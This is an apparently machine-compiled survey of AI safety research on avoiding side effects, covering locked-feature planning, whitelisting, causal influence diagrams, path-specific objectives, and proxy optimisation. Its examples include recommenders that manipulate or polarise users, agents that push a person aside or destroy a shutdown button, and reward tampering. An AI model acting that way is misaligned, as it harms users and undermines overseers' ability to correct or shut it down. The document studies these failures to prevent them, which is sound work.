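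The robot can stop with a plan when some route changes only free features, and it can give up when every route changes at least one locked feature. Two heuristics in the follow-up choose questions by how much progress they are likely to make towards either result. In 200 trials per setting, on 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the best question took about 41 seconds per question, and the heuristics were much faster.

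If a robot proves that there is no safe policy, it tells the user and stops. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that stopping does not suit tasks where some harm is unavoidable and the agent should keep it small. The paper's example is a self-driving car that could splash pedestrians because every route to its destination has puddles.

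### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee is a conditional. A policy that satisfies the linear program never changes anything the user wants left alone, *if* all of the following hold:

- The agent knows the complete model of the environment, including what each action does.
- The agent's lists of free and locked features agree with the user's.
- Every component the user cares about appears in the state description.
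- Whether a feature is free does not depend on any other feature (in the basic version).
- Features stay as they are unless the agent changes them.

The first premise fails if, for example, the model omits the causal link between the robot's brush and a vase on a shelf. The program then assigns zero visits to states with a broken vase, even though the real robot shakes the vase off the shelf and onto the floor.

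Wrongly assuming independence can be harmless. If all the boxes belong together and one answer covers them all, a robot that assumes independence just asks more questions than it needs to. The mistake is more serious when a permission is conditional. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who accepts open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay shut. Marking both kinds of door as free would let the cat out, and the program would still count the policy as safe. They sketch an extension with more detailed permissions, such as a door that the robot may open but must close before it finishes, but this adds many more combinations to plan for.

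Zhang and colleagues state the last premise in the 2020 paper. The program compares each state with the initial one, regardless of who made the change. If a locked feature is about to change by itself, a policy is safe only if it prevents the change, and there may be no such policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found a similar problem with penalties for departing from the starting state. In their simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Under two of the three penalties they tested, the agent took the dish off the belt.

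When these premises hold, the guarantee for locked features does not weaken as the agent becomes more capable. The constraint applies to states, not actions, so a robot that gains an arm is still forbidden to enter a state with a broken vase. Better planning makes no difference either, since the program already finds the best plan. The free features are more at risk as capability grows. A user who let the robot move the chairs probably expected it to nudge them while sweeping, but a more capable robot could stack them against the fire exit.

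### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Zhang and colleagues keep a list of locked features, but it does little for safety. The linear program treats locked and unknown features identically, so the robot would be just as safe if the user erased the locked list. It would only ask some unnecessary questions about features such as the priceless vase. Safety depends on the list of free features, so the method is in effect a list of permitted changes.

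A list of forbidden changes, by contrast, lets the agent change anything that isn't on it. If the user forgets the cat, a forbidden list leaves it unprotected, while a permitted list protects it, though the robot may have to take a longer route. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), a post by the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout), relies on this asymmetry. Turner writes that an incomplete list of permitted changes means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior." One reply notes that people in computer security prefer permitted lists for the same reason.

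Turner's proposal, *whitelisting*, permits kinds of change instead of whole components. The agent represents its surroundings as a set of objects and assigns probabilities to what each object is. If an action changes these beliefs, for example from "vase" to "shards", the agent is penalized in proportion to the probability shifted, unless that change is on the list. The agent learns the list from examples of acceptable changes. Each listed change applies in only one direction, so an agent allowed to mend a vase is not thereby allowed to break one. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With whitelisting and a reasonable amount of sensor noise, the agent finished every level without a side effect.

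In the discussion below the post, TurnTrout compares whitelisting with the method of Zhang and colleagues. Whitelisting does not need a complete model or a full list of features, and it works when outcomes are uncertain. It penalizes unlisted changes instead of forbidding them, so the agent can still act when no perfect plan exists. However, the agent can also break a vase if the reward outweighs the penalty, which the linear program would never allow.

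The replies raise several difficulties, including how far the agent should generalise from its examples. To let a robot repaint tiles in any colour, the designer would want it to treat permission to change red to blue as covering every other pair of colours. But a traffic-light system that generalised in the same way might treat permission to change a light from red to green as permission to change it from green to red. Turner accepted that the agent would probably have to do without some harmless repainting.

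A bigger problem is what Turner calls *clinginess*, where the agent avoids making unlisted changes and also prevents other people from making them. One commenter considers this the most damaging flaw, because adding a safeguard to a well-behaved system should not make it behave worse. Another suggests penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replies that this would not be enough, because people also react to what the agent does, and the agent would still count their reactions as its own side effects.

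Permitted lists may also become impractically long. A commenter points out that a task like "make money" has many side effects however the agent does it, and that these can be welcome, such as satisfied customers, or unwelcome, such as a hacked bank. To tell them apart, the agent would need a detailed model of what its user values, and the commenter suspects that it would then not need a separate list. Turner answers that the list is a backup in case the agent's values turn out to be wrong. That seems reasonable, but a backup that covers only narrow tasks is much less useful for an agent with broad ones.

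### Features that nobody listed

Locking unknown features protects only features that the agent's description already includes but whose status the agent has yet to learn. For example, the designer may have included the carpet in the description but forgotten to ask whether the robot may dirty it. Locking does not protect features that the designer left out of the description.

If the designer in the switch example leaves the carpet out of the robot's description, a state with a clean carpet and a state with a dirty one become the same state. The route across the carpet then changes only the robot's position and the switch, both of which are free. The linear program therefore returns this route as safely optimal before the robot has asked any questions, and the robot dirties the carpet. Asking questions would not help, because the robot can ask only about features in its description. The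 mathematics is correct, but its constraints can cover only those features.

Krakovna and colleagues call the approach promising but not general, because it relies on state features. Saisubramanian and colleagues extend the criticism to several other methods for avoiding side effects, including penalties for departing from a baseline. They observe that an agent's description of its environment often contains only what its task requires. A description built for floor cleaning would include dirt and furniture but perhaps not the noise that keeps a baby awake.

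Whitelisting has the same limit. TurnTrout gives the example of an agent that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive. This erases all the data, but the agent gets no penalty because the drive is still a hard drive. The limit can also appear later, if the agent starts to describe its environment differently. Suppose the list does not permit breaking a floor into tiles. If the agent comes to represent the floor as already being many separate tiles, removing one no longer counts as breaking the floor, so the same list no longer protects the floor.

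One response, used in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), is for the agent to learn from people's feedback a penalty for side effects that its model leaves out. The agent doesn't need to represent the harm itself. As Saisubramanian and colleagues explain, observing the conditions that trigger it may be enough. A robot with no concept of a dirty carpet can still learn that people object when it drives over certain squares. But somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with what the robot did, which is easy with a muddy carpet and much harder with damage that appears months later or in another building.

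## Formal guarantees that remove the motive to use fragile components

A designer can't keep every fragile component unchanged. A news recommender shifts its readers' tastes a little with every article it shows, so a rule that tastes must never change would leave it nothing to recommend. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent affect fragile components but change the score that training maximises, so that the agent gains nothing from any change it causes in them. To prove that this works, they use a precise test from research on causal diagrams for whether an agent has a motive to influence something.

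### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means one variable directly influences another, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Decision analysts traditionally used these diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a trained system will do.

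One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Leaving aside what the system knows about the user, there are two routes from its choice to its reward:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The system can get clicks directly, by showing posts that suit the user, or indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, for instance with polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The designers want it to use only the direct route.

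The diagram shows which variables influence which, but not by how much. To calculate anything, the designer also needs a function for each variable that gives its value from the variables with arrows into it and random noise. Suppose an apolitical post has a 40% chance of a click, whatever the user's opinions. A political post polarises the user, which gives it an 80% chance of a click, but it would have only a 30% chance if the user's opinions had stayed the same. A system that maximises clicks shows the political post.

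### A test for motive

An *instrumental control incentive* on a component X is a motive to influence X as a means to reward. In the definition of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has this incentive if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative action a for which

E[U(X_a)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the total reward when the agent follows π*. U(X_a) is the total reward when the agent still follows π* but X takes the value it would have had after action a. Both expectations are conditional on what the agent has observed.

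In the example, the optimal policy shows the political post and has an 80% chance of getting a click. If the system showed the same post but the user had the opinions an apolitical post would have produced, the chance would fall to 30%. Because of this difference, the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a simple check on the diagram can replace this calculation. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X with X_a changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a reward, changing X can't affect the reward. Either missing path therefore rules out the incentive. When the full path exists, they show that some choice of functions produces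 the incentive, though others may not.

The test requires that the agent have both a use for X and a way to influence it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that an earlier definition left out the second condition. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. In the Alignment Forum post *incentives from a causal perspective*, a Mr Jones would like to control the weather but has no instrumental control incentive on it, because his decisions don't affect it. An agent can therefore acquire a new incentive without any change in its goals. If someone gave the chess program a way to send its opponent threatening messages, the diagram would gain an arrow and the program might gain a motive to frighten people.

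Researchers also use the test to check other training methods. *MONA* (2025) examines agents that learn from the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward that follows its action, while a MONA agent has one only on the state and rewards that come directly after the action.

### Cutting the paths

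Everitt and colleagues suggest repairing the recommender by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts. The user's changed opinions then no longer affect the reward. However, if the model learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, the reward will include the effects of manipulation. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post on its own.

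Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to any environment split into a robust part S and a fragile part Z. Because each part can affect the other and the reward, many paths lead from the first action through Z to a reward. The *path-specific objective* removes them in four steps.

1. **Reduce the problem to one decision.** The test works for a single decision, so the designer treats only the current action as a choice. For later actions, the designer fills in the policy π that the agent currently expects to follow.
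2. **Cut the arrows into the fragile part.** These are the arrows from each action to the next value of Z and from each value of S to the next value of Z. Cutting only the arrows from actions would leave an indirect route. A recommender could make readers more loyal, and loyal readers might then change their tastes because they read more.
3. **Fill in the missing values.** The fragile components still need values, because S and the reward depend on them. The designer picks a default action ā and uses Z_ā, the values that Z would have had after ā.
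4. **Maximise what remains.** The agent chooses the action with the highest score.

The score of an action a is

PSO(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)] − E[U(ā, Z_ā)],

where U(a, Z_ā) is the total reward from action a when the fragile components behave as if the agent had taken ā. The second term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The formula follows Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of a path-specific effect, which measures what happens when a change spreads along some arrows but not others.

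If the apolitical post is the default action in the earlier example, the calculation now gives the political post a 30% chance of a click, because it uses the opinions the user would have had after the apolitical post. The political post scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, while the apolitical post scores 0. The system therefore shows the apolitical post, although the political one would actually have earned twice as many clicks.

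### Proposition 1

Farquhar and colleagues state the guarantee in two parts as Proposition 1. For any environment split into robust components S and fragile components Z, the diagram with the arrows cut allows no instrumental control incentive on any fragile component. The path-specific objective for an action a also equals, apart from a constant, the total reward that a would earn if the fragile components took the values Z_ā.

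The first part follows from the path test, because after the cuts no directed path leads from the action to Z, so none can lead through Z to a reward. The second part follows from Pearl's definition, under which every function that took the real value of Z as an input now takes Z_ā and everything else works as before. The designer can therefore calculate the score by running a simulator normally and overwriting the fragile components.

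The proof must then connect the altered diagram to an agent in the real environment, where Z still depends on the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent's incentives depend on the problem for which it is optimal. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is also optimal for ordinary reward in the altered one, so its incentives can be read from the altered diagram.

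This makes the guarantee less sensitive to planning ability than one that relies on the agent missing a harmful plan. A better planner that maximises the same score still gains nothing by changing Z. But the result doesn't show that training will produce an agent that is optimal for this score, and an agent that has learned to pursue something else may have other motives.

### Choosing the default

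In practice, the designer has to estimate how the fragile components would have behaved under the default. Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

| Baseline | Values filled in for the fragile components | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that would result if a trusted policy chose the actions | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | Those given by a rule for how the components usually change | The designer knows their usual course |
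| Fixed | Their starting values | They would change little anyway |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the others as rules of thumb. For a news recommender, the trusted policy might be a human editor's front page. A state baseline might include the rise in interest in football before a World Cup. A fixed baseline would miss that rise, so the system would evaluate its June recommendations using readers' tastes from March.

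The values in any of these baselines must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly. If the designer updated the baseline by measuring readers' tastes after each recommendation, the path through tastes would reappear. Ordinary training in effect uses the values that the agent's own behaviour produces.

Several older proposals are versions of the same method. The frozen model of user preferences uses a fixed baseline. Some methods for stopping an agent from tampering with its reward function use a policy baseline, evaluating the agent with the function that would have existed without its interference. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these methods also need the fragile part to be stable, an assumption that earlier work had not acknowledged.

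### The proposal by Taylor and Olah

The general idea goes back at least to *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), which formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. An agent maximises some quantity as if its action had no effect on one variable, called the channel. In Taylor's example, the channel is whether anyone presses the agent's shutdown button. The agent has four options, and its score depends on whether someone has pressed the button.

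| Action | What happens to the button | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | A person presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

The agent loses a paperclip by destroying the button and gains nothing, because the effect on the button doesn't count. But no single action is stable. If the agent plans to make 10 paperclips, someone will press the button, and given that, it would have scored more by shutting down. If it plans to shut down, nobody will press the button, and given that, it would have scored more by making paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random with equal probability. Each then has an expected score of 5, compared with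 4.5 for destroying the button.

Taylor takes the channel's values from the agent's own behaviour, so the best choice depends on how the agent chooses, and the agent has to randomise. Farquhar and colleagues let the designer choose the default independently of that behaviour. They also cover many time steps, in which robust and fragile components affect each other, while Taylor mostly considers single decisions. Taylor expected the channel to be hard to define precisely in any practical case, and splitting the environment into fragile and robust parts raises the same difficulty.

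### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate their objective in a very small environment, where an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts. The short path is quick, but a person is standing on it next to a river, and the agent can push the person into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
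|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

The person's position is the fragile component. A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective with a fixed baseline scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that scoring, the short path is blocked even after barging, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

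To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, a correction the designer would not have in practice. They test one version of their agent that always follows its policy and another that takes a random action 10% of the time.

| Agent | Reward earned | Return after the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, deterministic | 1 | 1 |
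| Path-specific, 10% random | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The random agent sometimes barges by accident. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 suggests that this happens in about one run in 20. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path and collects 10. This is consistent with its training because the baseline is reset to the person's current position at each decision. An agent that took the long path after an accident would give up 9 points without helping the person.

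Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this flexibility. It would be less attractive if the agent could also pull the person out, because the path-specific objective would give it no reason to do so unless it were rewarded for the rescue in some other way. They also acknowledge that a penalty for barging would solve this particular problem, but their method is for components such as political views, where nobody knows what penalty to write.

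### No motive does not mean no influence

The proposition rules out a motive to control the fragile part, but not side effects on it. Suppose the political post in the earlier example had a 50% chance of a click from a user with unchanged opinions, instead of 30%. Its path-specific score would then be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the system would show the post and polarise the user, even if polarised users were no more likely to click.

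Philosophers and lawyers make a similar distinction between what people intend and what they merely bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention for artificial agents using the same kind of causal model. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would find some other action just as good if that action also guaranteed the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. Bob therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew he would do both.

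Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for this kind of intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. This supports the claim that the path-specific objective removes something worth calling intention. But that may be little comfort to Alice, because the objective doesn't rule out the broader legal notion of indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

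Removing the motive to influence a component can remove helpful influence too. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) classifies a method based on Taylor's proposal as a path-specific objective. The method gives an agent no incentive to manipulate a human's decision about whether to shut it down. The agent has a reason to prepare for a shutdown instruction and to avoid building subagents that would ignore one. But it has no incentive to make sure the human is properly informed, since informing people also influences their decisions.

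### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption, that the fragile part is stable, is easier to disprove than to prove. Farquhar and colleagues consider it reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function. The assumption would fail if the articles a reader finds most interesting were also the ones that radicalise the reader. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a related counterexample in which a component is statistically linked to the reward.

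Stability also depends on how much the agent does. A system that recommends a few articles a week may not change a person's political views, but one that writes most of what the person reads may change them considerably, even without a motive to do so. Testing stability with the first system would give a designer little evidence about the second.

The causal diagram must also be correct. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams that give the same probabilities for every outcome under every policy. Only the diagram that shows the environment's full causal structure reveals the agent's control incentive. A designer could therefore have a diagram that fits all the data and still miss a motive. Everitt and colleagues think this problem is partly manageable, because many of the arrows follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. They also acknowledge that causal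 relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. This limit matters for an agent that gains new tools, since each tool may add an arrow.

The split is part of the graph, so if a designer mistakenly puts a component on the robust side, the path-specific objective does not remove the agent's motive to exploit it. The agent may be unable to act on that motive until someone gives it a new tool.

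Even with the right graph, experiments alone can't generally measure the path-specific score over more than one time step. Suppose a recommender shows a reader an article today. The method keeps the direct effect of the reader's loyalty tomorrow on later clicks, but cuts its effect on the reader's later tastes. The score therefore combines the loyalty that follows from today's article with the tastes that would have followed from a default article. No reader sees both articles under the same conditions, and showing them to different groups wouldn't reveal how the two outcomes are related in one person.

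In a simulator, the designer can run the same reader twice with the same random numbers and combine the results. Outside a simulator, the designer needs further assumptions or an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues note that their baselines remove the control incentive even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as the values don't depend on the agent's action, though an inaccurate estimate may still lead the agent to choose bad recommendations. The designer also has to observe the fragile part to some extent, which is difficult when that part is something like a person's beliefs.

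### A broader notion of influence

Whether the lack of a motive is enough depends on how harmful accidental influence is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents whose actions can change people's preferences, beliefs or emotions. Let θ₀, θ₁, … be the course of a person's mental state over time, as far as it affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions. An objective creates an incentive for influence, in their sense, if every optimal policy π* gives

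P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the agent does nothing).

This definition includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on anyone's preferences, but if random behaviour tends to push preferences in some direction, successful training will still change them. They therefore say that the objective creates an incentive for influence. They adopt the broader definition because the narrower approach relies on accidental effects being fairly harmless, which they doubt is true in many real settings. They cite the recommender simulation of Farquhar and colleagues, in which users' preferences were not stable.

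They also criticise the objective itself, which they group with methods that evaluate an agent by the preferences people would have had without it. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to become a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate life as a poet. Without the assistant, Derek would still want to be a poet, so an assistant that serves that preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The assistant has no motive to change what he wants, yet his preferences change because it has given him what he originally wanted.

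Another example suggests that cutting the path can do more harm than leaving it alone. Clickbait earns more reward than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions readers and lowers later rewards. An ordinary agent that plans far enough ahead learns to show news until the final step. An agent that evaluates every action as if readers never became disillusioned shows clickbait every time. The ordinary agent protects readers' trust because its later rewards depend on it, and the alternative objective removes this reason along with any motive for manipulation.

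Defenders of the narrower definition can reply that a motive makes harm much more likely when a component is hard to damage by accident. An agent that gains from opening a puzzle box will search for the right spots to press, and a better planner will search more effectively, while an agent that gains nothing has no reason to search. For Farquhar and colleagues, side effects that an objective encourages are an important subject for future work.

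A drawback of the broader definition is that it counts any departure from what would have happened without the agent, including changes people would welcome. For example, a patient might use a therapy chatbot to change unhealthy patterns of thought. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that forbids all influence in their sense, and find that doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They conclude that such a rule may be too conservative to be practical.

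A designer can use the two definitions together. A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds an *impact incentive*, an agent's tendency to influence a component either to get reward or as a side effect. In the recommender example with the 50% chance of a click, the system has no control incentive on the user's opinions after the cuts, but it does have an impact incentive. A designer who checked only for a control incentive would miss that the system polarises the user.

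## Formal arguments on what growing reach does to a fixed split

The guarantees of Zhang and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both apply to an agent with a given set of actions. A formal definition of reach lets us state when a new tool or permission can make an old label wrong.

### Reach can grow but not shrink

Let Π be the set of policies available to an agent, and let P_π(X) stand for the probabilities of the later values of a component X when the agent follows policy π. The agent's reach is

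Reach(Π) = {X : P_π(X) ≠ P_π′(X) for some π and π′ in Π}.

So a component is within reach if some choice between two available policies makes a difference to it.

Suppose the agent gains new policies and keeps all its old ones, so that Π is a subset of a larger set Π′. Then Reach(Π) is a subset of Reach(Π′), because if X is in Reach(Π), two policies in Π give X different probabilities, and both of those policies are also in Π′. Reach(Π′) may also contain components that Reach(Π) does not, since a new policy may change a component that no old policy affected. A component that a designer called robust because it was unreachable can therefore lose that status, and gaining more policies will not restore it.

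The result assumes that the environment stays the same and that the agent keeps its old policies. A new arm that makes a robot too wide for the kitchen door removes some policies while adding others, so the robot's reach may shrink. People can also reduce the robot's reach by taking away a tool or fitting a lock.

Checking upgrades one at a time isn't enough. A robot that can both carry a stool and climb can reach a high shelf, but a robot with only one of these abilities can't.

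Reach, as defined here, doesn't measure how much difference the agent can make. A floor-level robot might be able to raise a vase's chance of breaking from 1% to 3%, while a robot with an arm can raise it to 100%. Adding policies also never reduces the largest difference that a choice of policy can make. Nor does it reduce *attainability*, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* defines as the highest probability of an outcome under any available policy. Unlike reach, attainability can be high for outcomes the agent can't affect. Tomorrow's sunrise is almost perfectly attainable for a cleaning robot, but it will happen whatever the robot does.

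Labels that rest on resilience can fail without any new action, if the agent simply acts more often. Suppose each step on a carpet flattens it by an amount d, and the carpet recovers at a rate set by a recovery time τ. If a robot steps on it once every T minutes, the flattening just after a step settles at

d / (1 − e^(−T/τ)).

With a recovery time of 10 minutes, this is barely more than d at one step an hour and about 10.5 times d at one step a minute.

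Research on helping agents learn faster uses a closely related idea, that some variables are *exogenous*, meaning their changes do not depend on the agent's actions, as rainfall does not depend on an irrigation controller. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) presents algorithms that find such variables and remove the part of the reward that comes from them, which would otherwise act as noise. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves that an agent can learn with much less experience when it knows which components are exogenous. Neither paper is about side effects, but in both the split depends on which actions the agent has. An agent that has learned to ignore a variable when planning may therefore have to learn about it again if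 a new tool lets it affect that variable.

### A wall that the designer left out

Suppose a robot has to cross a floor nine squares wide and three deep, from the left end of the bottom row to a switch at the right end. A wall fills the two lower squares of the middle column, so the robot can get past only along the top row. Its best route goes up two squares, right eight and down two, which takes 12 steps.

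The designer lists three features. The robot's position and the switch are free, and a vase off to one side is locked. The model represents the wall only as two squares that the robot can't enter, not as a feature. That leaves 25 positions for the robot, two settings for the switch and two conditions for the vase, or 100 states.

Then someone fits the robot with a cutting tool. The model gains one action, which takes the robot from the square on one side of the wall to the square on the other in one step. The robot now rolls three squares, cuts through and rolls three more, taking seven steps in all. If reaching the switch gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the value of the best policy rises from 0.9¹² (about 0.28) to 0.9⁷ (about 0.48).

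The linear program of Zhang and colleagues returns the new route as safely optimal. The vase is whole in every state the robot visits, so every constraint on a listed feature still holds. But the robot has cut a hole in the wall of the house. The model has no state in which the wall has a hole, so the robot will plan to cut it again on the way back.

This differs from the case where a designer forgets to describe the carpet, because the robot could dirty the carpet from the start. Leaving out the wall did no harm while the robot couldn't affect it, and a careful auditor could have approved the list before the upgrade.

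If the designer adds the wall as a locked feature, the best route takes 12 steps again. But preparing for every possible upgrade would mean adding a feature for every piece of scenery. Each feature with two values doubles the number of states, so 20 of them would turn 100 states into more than 100 million. Reviewing the description whenever the agent gains an action takes less work, but somebody has to know what the new action can change. A designer may not know this if the action has effects through hidden causal links.

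### When every action affects everything

Instead of using lists, a designer could penalize the agent for the number of variables it affects, which would cover the wall even if no one mentioned it. Arbital describes how such a measure could fail through a *context change*, in which a safeguard that worked for a weaker agent stops working as the agent considers more options.

Suppose a plan's score is its reward minus 0.1 for each variable it affects. In a coarse model with 1,000 variables, a careful plan has a reward of 10 and affects 3 variables, while a careless one has a reward of 12 and affects 40. The careful plan scores 9.7 and the careless one scores 8, so the agent prefers the careful plan. Later the agent learns more physics, and in its updated model every action affects all 1,000 variables. Each plan now has a penalty of 100, so the careful plan scores −90 and the careless one scores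 −88, and the agent prefers the careless plan. Even doing nothing gets the full penalty, because deciding to do nothing moves electrons in the agent's circuits. The penalty is therefore at its maximum whatever the agent does and no longer influences the choice.

The agent's model has changed but its reach has not, because the careful plan always moved those distant atoms slightly. Under the strict definition, almost everything nearby is within reach of almost any agent, so a useful definition needs a threshold below which an effect doesn't count. Someone has to choose that threshold, probably a different one for each component.

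Arbital warns that the failure might not show up in training, when the agent's model is still small. An agent that was safe in tests would then become unsafe later, possibly when it was too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

Measuring the size of effects, instead of counting them, avoids this failure but has trouble with chaotic systems such as the weather. If any action will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, an agent gets no larger a penalty for deliberately causing a hurricane than for flapping a butterfly's wings. One suggested repair is to penalize only the effects that the agent can foresee. The entry's objection is that an agent could then release poison without penalty as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The repair also makes the penalty depend on the agent's forecasting skill, so an action that carries no penalty for a poor forecaster could carry a large one for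 a good forecaster.

A more capable agent may also start considering remote possibilities. If it sees one chance in a billion of an impact of size one trillion, the expected penalty is 1,000, which would far outweigh the rewards in the example above. The agent would then spend its effort reducing tiny probabilities. To prevent this, the penalty must not grow faster than the probability shrinks.

A list of protected components avoids these problems, because a vase is either whole or broken no matter how finely the agent models its atoms. The designer seems to have to choose between a list that can leave out the wall and a general measure that can stop distinguishing between plans.

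### Optimising for part of what matters

The wall example concerns a single new action. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) covers the limit, where an agent pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can. Its model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor that it can't fall below. The agent maximises a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

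By Theorem 1, if the agent's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would improve the agent's score, so optimisation would not yet have settled.

Theorem 2 identifies when reaching the floor is a disaster. Its condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least u to the person is *compact*. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. This condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every unmentioned attribute and every level u, full optimisation eventually takes the person's utility to u or below whenever that attribute's floor is low enough. Under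 this condition, low enough floors can therefore make the losses arbitrarily large.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because those are easier to measure.

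Suppose each attribute has a floor of zero. In the best possible state, all four are at 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and quality ends with each of them at √50, or about 7.07, and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The table shows one path to this second state, starting with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total utility |
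|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step is especially wasteful because it raises the proxy by only about 0.14 and lowers total utility by almost 1.9. The loss in this example is bounded, however, because squares increase again as values fall below zero, so the constraint makes sense only for floors of zero or higher. The unbounded losses of Theorem 2 require a different cost function.

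The model has no separate term for reach, because it assumes that the agent can trade any attribute for any other. If those trades are restricted, the same proxy can raise or lower the total, depending on which attributes the system can change. If the system in the first row of the table can change neither diversity nor well-being, it has no resources to work with and the total stays at 16. If it can change diversity but not well-being, diversity falls to zero, revenue and quality rise to about 5.05 each, and the total rises to about 17.1. If it can change both, the total falls to 14.1.

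### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorems depend on several assumptions. All the attributes compete for the same resources, so a gain in one eventually requires a loss in another. If advertising revenue instead depended on a healthy community, a system that pursued revenue would have a reason to protect well-being. The agent also optimizes the same proxy until it reaches the limit, and the theorems don't determine how long that takes.

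Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the harm also depends on the floors and on where the world starts. In Neth's example, the proxy counts happiness but not beauty. Beauty cannot fall below its floor, which limits the damage. Full optimisation ends with a total of about 4.25 across the two features, which is a loss if both start at 3 and a slight gain if both start at 2.

Neth also finds compactness too demanding because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which requires that some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Whenever this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. In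 the recommender example, the best total without any well-being is about 17.3, so the condition holds if the total starts above that. The condition is not necessary for harm, though. A total that starts at 16 does not meet it but still falls, because diversity also drops to zero.

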